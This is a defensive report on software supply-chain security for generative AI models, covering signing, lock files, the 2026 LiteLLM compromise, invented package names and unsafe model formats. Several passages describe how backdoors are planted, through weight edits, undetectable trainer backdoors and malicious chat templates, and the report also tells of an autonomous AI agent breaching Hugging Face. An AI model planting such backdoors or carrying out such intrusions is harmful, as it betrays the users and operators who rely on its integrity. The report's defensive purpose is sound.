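# Software supply-chain security for generative AI: signing, integrity checks and secure build pipelines

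## What a generative AI system is built from and where it can be tampered with

Software supply-chain security is the practice of checking that a program's third-party parts are what their makers released and that nobody has altered them on the way into the finished product. Most programs contain more borrowed code than original code, so an attacker who compromises one widely used part can reach everyone who builds on it.

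A generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or code, borrows even more than ordinary software does. Besides code, it needs training data and weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Few organisations can afford to produce good weights from scratch, so most download them from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish models and datasets. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models there, and cites earlier research that found dependencies between models are poorly tracked and often unstated. An artifact is anything in this supply chain that somebody builds, stores and passes on, such as a code package, a model, a dataset or a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run).

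In March 2026, the security agencies of eight countries issued joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (NCSC New Zealand), which divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system for checking models and datasets as they load, instead divides the chain into dataset providers, model providers, hubs and users. According to the paper, an attacker can change a model or dataset as it travels between these parties, while it is in the user's own storage, or by breaking into the hub. Insiders can also tamper with models, and the paper mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

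### An example system

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to draft replies for its customer-support staff. The file sizes in this example match those of real files. The company downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters, also called weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 16 GB, split across four files. The company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the company's own data, here 50,000 past support records. It then quantizes the result, storing each weight at lower precision, and gets a single file of about 5 GB that runs on cheaper machines. A small Python program, the gateway, receives each request, passes it to the model and returns the reply.

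Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is one such model. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured it at 14.96 GiB (16.06 GB), or about 8.03 billion weights at two bytes each. People usually shrink such models with a tool from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The tool's documentation, *quantize*, gives 4.89 bits per weight for a common 4-bit format, which works out to 4.9 GB for 8.03 billion weights. A Hugging Face user, ngxson, published a quantized copy, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, as a single 4.92 GB file.

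### From source code to a served model

The company has the most control over its own source code. Developers can change it, and so can anyone who steals a developer's login or otherwise gets write access to the repository.

Both the gateway and the training scripts import Python packages, which import other packages. A package's maintainers can change it, and so can anyone who takes over a maintainer's account. An attacker can also publish a malicious package under a name similar to a familiar one, so that someone who mistypes the name installs it. New Zealand's NCSC reports that in 2024 an attacker compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also got cryptocurrency-mining malware. An imported package normally runs with all the rights of the program that imports it, so a malicious package in the training job can read the support records or alter the weights as the job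 saves them.

Customers wrote much of the text in the 50,000 records, even though the records look like internal data. Outsiders can therefore add text to the training set without breaking into anything, and employees with access to the records can edit them later. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Gan and Ghodsi cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that a person who buys an expired domain on such a list can serve new content in place of the original.

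Whoever trained the base weights decided what they do. After training, anyone who controls the publisher's account or the model hub can replace the files. Some model formats can also carry code that runs when a user loads the file, so loading a malicious file can compromise the computer before the model produces any output.

During fine-tuning, people and programs with access to the training machine can change the data, settings or output. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could swap the finished model for another between the end of training and publication. Many teams also fine-tune by producing an adapter, a small file of extra weights loaded on top of the base model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a malicious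 adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, so a check on the four base files alone would pass.

Quantization rewrites nearly every weight. In the simpler formats that Kurt describes, the tool takes 32 weights at a time, picks one scale for the block and stores each weight as a small whole number. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as 3 and later read back as 0.03. These rounding errors affect behaviour: in Kurt's tests, the smallest 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 77.6% for the original. A change in behaviour after quantization therefore does not prove tampering, and the rounding can hide a malicious change.

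The example company quantizes its own model, but many users download a file that a third party has quantized. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether anyone could check such files against the weights they supposedly came from. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files (GGUF is llama.cpp's single-file format), 198 qualified for the study, and none of those recorded everything someone else would need to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes. The paper points out that a signature on the quantized file would not prove that it came from those weights, since a dishonest quantizer can also validly sign a doctored file.

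The zero partly reflects how strict the test was. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone, though a checker can sometimes guess the missing details. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two facts that the publisher's description left out: a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision chosen for each part of the model. Seven of eight files then came out bit-for-bit identical on an ordinary x86 processor. This is encouraging for companies that quantize their own models, because they can record those facts themselves.

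The bundle that finally goes onto the server contains the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), and the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The gateway and the program that runs the model are deployed alongside it, usually in a container image. Anyone who can write to the server's storage, or to the registry that holds the image, can change any of this after every earlier check has passed.

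### How a model differs from ordinary software

A reviewer who suspects a hidden function in ordinary code can read the source or, failing that, disassemble the compiled program. Nobody can yet read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and tell what its maker intended. A model can therefore pass all its normal tests and still contain a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it.

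Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors by editing the weights of finished models, then had AI agents build a detector for such edits. Without a clean copy for comparison, the detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Those rates are good for a first check of a suspicious file, but they would produce too many false alarms to screen a whole hub well. If 10 of a hub's 10,000 models carried such an edit, the detector would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 970 clean models, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. The test covered only the kind of edit that Zeng and colleagues had devised. They recommend comparing a model with the base model it is said to derive from, and they warn that passing an audit does not guarantee that a model is clean.

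A backdoor planted by the original trainer may be even harder to find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can produce a model that is statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, even to someone who has every weight. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. The proof does not show that such a backdoor could make a chatbot run a command, and it covers feedforward networks, which are simpler than today's language models. Still, it is a reason to ask who trained a model and how, rather than rely only on inspecting its weights.

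Models are also much larger than typical code packages, which can be hashed in an instant. The example model has four weight files of several gigabytes each, plus configuration and tokenizer files. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Delays like that tempt people to check once at download and never again. Signing every file separately would also allow files from different versions to be mixed, so CoSAI recommends a single signed manifest that lists the hash of each file in the model.

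The manifest has to cover more than the weights, because the model's behaviour also depends on the other files. The chat template is the clearest example, since it runs at every request and can add instructions that the user never sees. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on other questions. Hugging Face's automated scans did not catch the altered files. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, and someone could have made such a change in any that include a template.

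Publishers who sign only the weights leave the template open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes weights-only signing as common practice, and finds that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have stopped the attack it studies, provided the template was clean when the publisher signed it.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

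The tools for checking artifacts come from cryptography, and each proves less than people tend to assume. It helps to separate four questions: whether a file has changed, who released it, how they made it, and whether it is safe to use.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, the most common method, it is 64 characters long whether the file holds a sentence or 5 GB of weights. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A matching hash therefore proves that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier, but the check is only as trustworthy as the source of the earlier hash. For example, Positron AI redistributes Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* on Hugging Face, and the model's page lists a SHA-256 hash for each of the four weight files. Checking a download against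 that page shows that the files arrived intact. However, anyone who took over Positron's account could replace both the files and the listed hashes, so a user needs to compare the hashes with those of Meta's own copy to confirm that the files are Meta's.

A *digital signature* ties the file to a key. The signer computes the hash and combines it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. Users therefore don't have to trust the hub, which can still lose or withhold a model but can't alter one unnoticed. The signature protects the file only between signing and verification, so if the weights contained a backdoor when they were signed, the signature will still verify.

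A public key is only a number, so users need to know whose it is. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given key belongs to a given person, company or automated process. It proves that the authority accepted this link when it issued the certificate. It does not show that the named party is honest or competent, and users must rely on the authority to do its job.

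A private key that lasts for years can be stolen at any point in that time. *Keyless signing*, which the open-source project Sigstore made popular, still uses a key despite its name, but the key exists for only minutes. The signer logs in, or an automated job identifies itself, and a certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate in the name of that person or job. The signature then proves that someone with control of the login or job signed the file, so an attacker who has taken over either one can also produce a valid signature.

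A *transparency log* helps with that last problem. It is a public record of signing events that anyone can add to, but nobody can remove entries from it unnoticed. An entry proves that a signature existed by a certain time. The company in the example could watch the log for signatures in its name that it never made. If nobody watches, the log only provides evidence after the fact.

An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and any other property, such as a test score. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI proposes that each user decide whose claims to believe and stop believing anyone caught lying. This works better for a company with a reputation than for an anonymous account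 on a hub.

A company can't tell from a signature or hash whether a model is safe to use, so it has to test the model and limit the damage if the tests miss something. Zeng and colleagues advise giving a model access to credentials and production systems only if it needs them, and requiring approval before consequential actions.

### MLOps and AIOps

The terms MLOps and AIOps are often confused. MLOps is the practice of training, releasing and operating machine-learning models through automated pipelines. AIOps is the use of AI to run IT operations in general, for example to read alerts, find the cause of a failure and fix it. *CoE-Ops* (2025) treats the two as separate branches that grew out of DevOps, the older practice of joining software development with operations. According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), the research firm Gartner introduced the term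 AIOps in 2016, and some writers have since extended it to include operations *for* AI, which is close to MLOps.

Supply-chain security has to cover both MLOps and AIOps. The example company's fine-tuning and release pipeline is MLOps, and it produces the artifacts that need protection. If the company later lets an AI agent respond to alerts by updating packages or restarting the gateway with a different model, that is AIOps, and the agent can also change what customers get.

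### Which check addresses which kind of tampering

The rows below follow the example system from its packages to the running service.

| What someone tampers with | Check that addresses it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A Python package, through a lookalike name or a malicious release | Vetting before the first installation, then pinning (naming the exact version by its hash) | A package that was already malicious when the company pinned it |
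| Support records, after collection | A signed list of hashes for the dataset | Text that customers planted before the company made the list, which calls for review and filtering |
| Base weights, at the hub or in transit | The original publisher's signature, or hashes from the publisher's own copy | A backdoor from the publisher's own training |
| A model file, by adding code that runs on loading | Formats that cannot hold code, scanning, and a first load on an isolated machine | Bad behaviour in the weights themselves |
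| The training or build job | Restricted access to the pipeline, and a signed provenance record | An insider who controls both the job and the record |
| The quantized file | Quantizing in-house, or repeating the quantization from recorded inputs and comparing hashes | A fault already present in the full-precision weights |
| The chat template, tokenizer or configuration | One signature over the whole bundle, and a comparison with the original files | An edit made before signing that reviewers overlook |
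| Files on the server, after approval | Verification each time the model loads | An attacker who can also switch off the verification |
| The signing login or signing job | Monitoring of the transparency log | Whatever users install before anyone notices |
| The weights, before anyone signed them | Comparison with the declared base model, weight audits, behaviour tests and limited permissions | A trigger that no test happened to include |

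## Installing software packages, including those an AI suggests

The example company's gateway probably needs a library for talking to language models, and installing it can also install dozens more. Python programmers usually get libraries from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, with an installer called pip. JavaScript programmers use a registry called npm.

When a developer runs `pip install litellm`, pip installs the newest release of the LiteLLM package, along with the newest acceptable release of every other package LiteLLM needs, known as transitive dependencies. Two people who run the same command a day apart can get different code, and neither has reviewed the difference. The measures below require a decision, or at least a delay, after a release is published and before it runs on a company machine.

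### Lock files and hashes

A lock file lists every package that a program needs, direct and transitive, with the exact version of each and the hash of each file. The developer lists the direct dependencies, and a tool works out the rest and generates the lock file. Every laptop, build job and server then installs from that file. With pip's `--require-hashes` option, the installation fails if a hash is missing or doesn't match. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks of March 2026 recommends `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` or `pipenv` for generating lock files. It warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it contains only names and versions.

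A lock file stops machines from automatically installing any version published after the developer generated it, which blocks new malicious versions but also security fixes. Someone therefore has to update the file regularly, often with the help of a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes new versions for a person to approve. If that person approves a malicious version, every machine that uses the file will install it.

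A company's lock file also doesn't protect other people who install a library the company publishes. For them, pip follows the version range in the library's own description, as the AI company FutureSearch explains in *LiteLLM Hack*. A range such as `litellm>=1.80` allows any later release, including a malicious one, while `litellm==1.80.0` allows only that version.

### Private mirrors and install scripts

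A private mirror is a package server that the company runs itself. It holds only packages that someone has approved, and developers and build jobs install only from it. An install therefore fails if the package name is misspelled or invented. The mirror also prevents a mix-up that the researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated in 2021, in which an installer fetches a stranger's public package because it has the same name as one of the company's internal packages.

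The company has to run the mirror's server, and developers have to wait for approvals. Many mirrors avoid the wait by fetching any public package on request, but they then pass along malware too. A mirror can also keep serving a bad release after the public registry deletes it, so the company needs a way to purge packages quickly. Inedo, which sells a private registry, suggests temporary exceptions for brand-new versions that fix a vulnerability.

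Some packages run their author's code during installation, for instance to compile a component. An attacker can use this to run malware before anyone has imported the package. In npm, the `--ignore-scripts` option turns off install scripts. In pip, `--only-binary :all:` accepts only prebuilt packages, which pip unpacks without running a build script. Packages that need compiling will then fail, and the company has to build them separately on an isolated machine. Neither option stops malicious code that runs later, when a program uses the package or when Python next starts.

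### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM, developed by BerriAI, gives programs a single interface to models from many providers, so machines that run it often hold access keys for several AI services. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. A compromised scanner is dangerous because, as Trend Micro points out, scanners need broad read access to the systems they check, including settings and memory.

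According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March a group calling itself TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. It also took over Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step that other projects add to their pipelines, and pointed 76 of the action's 77 version labels at malicious code. TeamPCP's later targets included the TanStack web libraries.

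Pipelines set to use an old, familiar version of the step now got the new code. The malware stole secrets before running the real scan, so the results looked normal. A minimum age for new releases would not have helped, since some of the version labels were years old. Aqua advises naming each pipeline step by its full commit hash, which nobody can point at different code.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), which gives the view of LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three causes of the compromise: LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning it, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent passwords for publishing releases. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access.

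Nobody has published proof of the exact route. Boost Security found that the pipeline runs it could inspect had installed a clean Trivy version, 0.69.3, and that LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use the hijacked action. But PyPI blames a movable reference to that action. Most accounts agree that a PyPI token leaked through Trivy and that someone then uploaded two new releases. The official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, gives only this outline.

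The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing the project's own pipeline. Its malware ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files, which can contain code, each time it starts, so the malware ran with every Python program in that environment, even those that never used LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that turning off install scripts gives no protection against this.

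The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and keys for AI services, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. It was exposed by a bug that made its start-up file launch another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until machines ran out of memory. A researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. By then the attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, and Boost Security found that this account was used to close the warning an hour later. Hijacked accounts buried the warning under nearly 300 meaningless comments.

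LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that users of its official Docker image were not affected because the image's build takes exact versions from a requirements file, so it did not pick up the two malicious releases. People who built their own image that day with an unpinned `pip install litellm` could get the malware, as could people who had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework that installed it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions.

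### How long it lasted and how many it reached

The malicious LiteLLM releases were probably available for 2 hours 32 minutes, the time PyPI reports between their upload and their quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. LiteLLM put the time at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch at 46. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, which fits the public warning at 11:48. If the 40-minute figure were correct, PyPI would have removed the releases well before it received any report about them. LiteLLM tells users to suspect any installation up to 16:00 that day.

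PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations did not pin a version and took the newest one. The download count may overstate the number of victims, because one build system may download the same package many times.

Security firms published larger numbers in August 2026, after obtaining files that the attackers had stolen. CloudSEK (2026) reported more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It later told The Hacker News (2026) that the 434,000 figure counts captured files and theft events, not separate pipelines, and that a match in its data does not show that anyone used the stolen credentials. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed a 153 GB archive and attributed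 all of it to LiteLLM. However, SOCRadar checked the dates on 2,188 organisations' records and found that 95% first appeared before 24 March, before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Most of the archive therefore seems to come from the Trivy compromise.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | Downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | Downloads before quarantine | Over 119,000 |
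| CloudSEK | Organisations linked to stolen files | Over 2,500 |
| Hudson Rock | Files in the archive | 433,909 |
| Hudson Rock | Pipeline records that it could link to a company | 118,829, from 2,488 company domains |
| SOCRadar | Organisations first seen before the LiteLLM releases | 2,085 of 2,188 |

Few organisations have confirmed harm. The Hacker News names Mercor, which said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. It also names the security company Checkmarx and the European Commission as victims of the Trivy stage. The Commission lost about 92 GB of compressed data from a cloud account. The true number of victims is certainly higher, since Hudson Rock found many files full of working passwords with nothing to identify their owner.

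Anyone who installed either version has to replace every secret the machine could read, because uninstalling the package doesn't undo the theft. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

### New files in old releases

An attacker could have used the stolen token to do something worse: add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. A release on PyPI can contain several files, for example one for each version of Python, and until July 2026 a project could add files to a release of any age. Someone who had pinned `litellm==1.80.0` by version alone might then have installed the malicious file, while an installer checking hashes from a lock file would have rejected it.

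PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that PyPI knows of no attack that added files to an old release, and that the LiteLLM compromise revived a discussion begun in 2024. The objection was that some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. A wider count in a Python forum thread, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, found 1,295 projects that had added a file of any kind to a release that old in about a year. Such projects can publish a new release instead.

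The rule would not have stopped LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, because both were new releases. Installers also cannot check whether a release is closed, so PyPI asks users not to rely on the rule yet, and hashes are still necessary.

### Choosing a minimum age for new releases

A minimum release age, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age. In pip 26.1 and later, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` sets a three-day cooldown. The equivalent in uv, another Python installer, is `exclude-newer = "P3D"`. Dependabot has applied a three-day cooldown to version updates by default since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

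The right length for the delay depends on how quickly people catch malicious releases and how much harm waiting does. For detection speed, consider both estimates of how long LiteLLM's malicious releases stayed online, and the case of Axios, a JavaScript library whose malicious releases stayed up for about three hours in 2026. To estimate the harm from waiting, suppose that the gateway's packages receive 12 security fixes a year, at different times, and that the company would otherwise install each one immediately.

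| Minimum age | LiteLLM, if online 40 minutes | LiteLLM, if online 2 h 32 min | Axios, about 3 hours | Added time with a known flaw, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Blocked | Installable for the last 92 minutes | Installable for the last 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 12 days |
| 7 days | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 84 days |

A one-hour wait is too short because it would not have blocked the Axios releases or, if PyPI's figure is right, LiteLLM's. A one-day wait would have blocked all of these releases. It would also have blocked the malicious version of Telnyx, another Python package compromised in the same campaign, which was available for 3 hours 42 minutes, and a separate malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026, which PyPI quarantined in under two hours according to GitGuardian (2026). A seven-day wait would have blocked nothing more in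 these cases and would have left the gateway with a known flaw for 23% of the year.

Letting security fixes skip the wait removes most of that drawback. Dependabot already proposes them immediately, and with pip a developer can override the setting for one exact version. The exemption should require an entry in a vulnerability database, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the release notes. Fixes that a maintainer publishes without such an entry will still wait. With this exemption, three days is a sensible default for most teams, since it also covers a compromised release published over a weekend.

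A cooldown only helps if someone finds the problem in the meantime. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the method as hoping that other people will spot the attack first. In LiteLLM's case they did, partly because the malware crashed their machines. If everyone waited three days, such crashes would come later, although researchers would still be scanning new PyPI uploads. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that an attacker leaves dormant.

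### Package names that an AI invents

The measures so far are meant for packages that exist, but AI models that write code sometimes tell users to install packages that don't. Usually the installation just fails. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation.

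In the first large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models programming questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Some questions came from Stack Overflow and others were written by a language model. The researchers checked the package names in the code against lists of real packages. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

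Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, he checked the package names in those answers against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if it had not existed when the model produced it.

| Model | Share of package references that were invented | Share of answers with at least one invented name |
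|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The open model, DeepSeek, is no longer much worse than the others, but the best rate has hardly changed since 2024. A team that gets 1,000 coding answers from these models can expect about 20 to 35 of them to include an invented package name. GPT-5.4-mini does well in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Churilov did not test coding agents that can look up packages as they work, or the stronger models released since, and either may do better.

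An attacker can put the same kinds of questions to popular models, note which false package names recur, and register them. Churilov estimates that a survey as large as his costs about $1,160. Anyone with an email address can register a name for free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering one of them could catch users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of those names.

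So far this seems to happen rarely. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past, so a model can send a user to a name that an attacker has already used. The attackers may not have got those names from an AI, since many malicious packages imitate ordinary typing mistakes.

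### Checking a name before installing it

A package that exists may still be the wrong one, so checking that it exists is not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. Their tool first looks up the package name on PyPI, then evaluates the package from its name and registry details. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`. Python code imports a popular image library as `PIL`, but the package to install is `Pillow`.

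Mismatches like that one also cause false alarms. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of invented packages because the code was correct and only the import name differed from the package name. An automatic check needs a table that maps import names to package names.

A developer can check a suggested package in a few minutes:

1. Find the project's own website or source repository, without using a link from the AI, and copy the package name from its installation instructions.
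2. Open the registry page for that exact name. Look at the date of the first upload, the number of releases and the maintainers, and check that the page and the repository link to each other.
3. Search for the name in OSV, a public database that includes records of malicious packages.
4. Ask whether the program needs the package at all. Python's standard library or an existing dependency may already do the job.
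5. Add the package to the lock file with its hash, and let the minimum age apply.

A minimum package age alone gives little protection against a name an AI invented, because an attacker can register the name and wait. If the name is not yet registered, the developer should delete it from the code and any instructions, since someone may register it later.

### Bringing AI-written code into review

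AI-written code should go through the same review as a new colleague's code. The AI tool proposes a change on a separate branch, the automated tests run, and a person who understands the change approves it before it joins the main code. The tool should not be allowed to approve its own work. A second AI model can help with the review but shouldn't be the only reviewer, since Churilov's results show that different models can invent the same package.

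New dependencies should be reviewed separately from the rest of a change, because reviewers can easily overlook one unfamiliar package in a long change. The pipeline should compare the old and new lock files, list every added package, and block the change until a named person has reviewed and approved each one, including transitive packages. The developer who requested the code should be able to explain why each direct dependency is there.

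A coding agent may install a package while it works, hours before anyone reviews the result, and any malware in the package will have run by then. The agent should therefore work in an isolated environment without company passwords, and install only from the private mirror. If the mirror doesn't have a package, the installation fails, and a person can check the name before anything runs.

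## Vetting a downloaded model before loading it

Downloading a model only copies files to disk. The risk begins when a program loads them, because some model formats can contain code that some programs will run. The time to check a model is therefore between downloading it and first loading it. How much checking it needs depends largely on its format.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has long saved weights this way, usually in files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.ckpt`. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can make Python import and call almost any function. An attacker can add a call that opens a command shell, and Python will run it while loading the file, before the user can test the model.

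*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two pickle files on Hugging Face that posed as an adapter. Loading them ran shell commands, read sensitive files and environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), and contacted outside servers. Adapters therefore need the same vetting as a full model.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded pickles with `weights_only=True` by default, which refuses functions that aren't on a short approved list. But older versions are still in use, some programs switch the setting off, and other libraries load pickles in their own way. In *CVE-2025-23298*, Girnus (2025) found that NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec library loaded saved models unsafely, so a malicious file could run code with full administrator rights.

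### Repositories that bring their own Python

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has built-in code for common model designs. The publisher of a model with an unusual design can include the necessary Python files in the repository and point to them with the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which means running a stranger's code, whatever format the weights are in.

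Datasets can also contain code, and in July 2026 an attacker used one to break into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the attacker used the dataset's loading script and code hidden in a configuration file template to run code on one of the company's processing machines. The attacker, which Hugging Face believes was an autonomous AI agent, then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models and has since blocked both methods of running code.

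### Configuration that a library turns into objects

Some libraries use a model's configuration file to decide which Python objects to create, so a file that appears to contain only names and numbers, such as the number of layers, can cause code to run. For example, the `instantiate()` function in Hydra, an open-source configuration tool, reads the name of a Python class or function from the configuration and calls it with the arguments supplied there. If the name refers to a function that runs system commands, Hydra will run the commands given in the configuration.

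Unit 42, a security company's research team, found three libraries that passed a downloaded model's metadata to this function: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from researchers at Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that models using these libraries had more than 10 million downloads. The researchers had seen no attacks that used the flaws as of December 2025, despite the article's headline. The NeMo flaw scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity and the Uni2TS flaw 9.8. The developers fixed all three libraries by the end of July 2025, and NVIDIA's fix is in NeMo 2.3.2.

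Even users who avoided pickle and left `trust_remote_code` off could have run an attacker's code through these libraries, so vetting a model includes updating the library that loads it.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file contains a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers), followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions for Python to run. The loader rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

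These guarantees cover one file, but the same repository can also include Python files, an unsafe configuration or a malicious chat template. The header can also hold free-form metadata, and Palo Alto Networks lists safetensors among the formats whose metadata can carry a dangerous Hydra entry. The safetensors loader won't act on such an entry, but a carelessly written library built on it might.

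### GGUF

A GGUF file also holds what a safetensors model keeps in separate configuration files, as NobodyWho explains. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the layout as a header and metadata, a table of tensors, padding, and then the weights. None of this is Python code, so GGUF avoids the pickle problem, but three other problems remain.

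The metadata includes the chat template, a small program written in Jinja2. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run it in a restricted engine that has no access to Python. However, Fogel and colleagues note that llama-cpp-python, which makes llama.cpp available to Python programs, once ran templates without such restrictions, so a template could run commands on the machine. A sandbox, which limits what code can reach, stops that attack but doesn't prevent a template from adding hidden instructions to a conversation, because templates are meant to add text.

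The second problem is unused space. Programs read only the parts of a GGUF file that the header points to, so anyone can append data after the last tensor without affecting the model or causing a warning.

Finally, the program that reads the file can have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records a flaw in llama.cpp that let a malformed GGUF file make the program read and write outside its own memory, which attackers can sometimes use to run code. The developers have fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes another flaw that can crash older versions of llama.cpp.

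| Format | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Nothing by itself; `weights_only=True` blocks unapproved functions | Any code, if a program loads it without that setting |
| Repository with its own Python | Nothing, once the user sets `trust_remote_code=True` | Any code, even if the weights are in a safe format |
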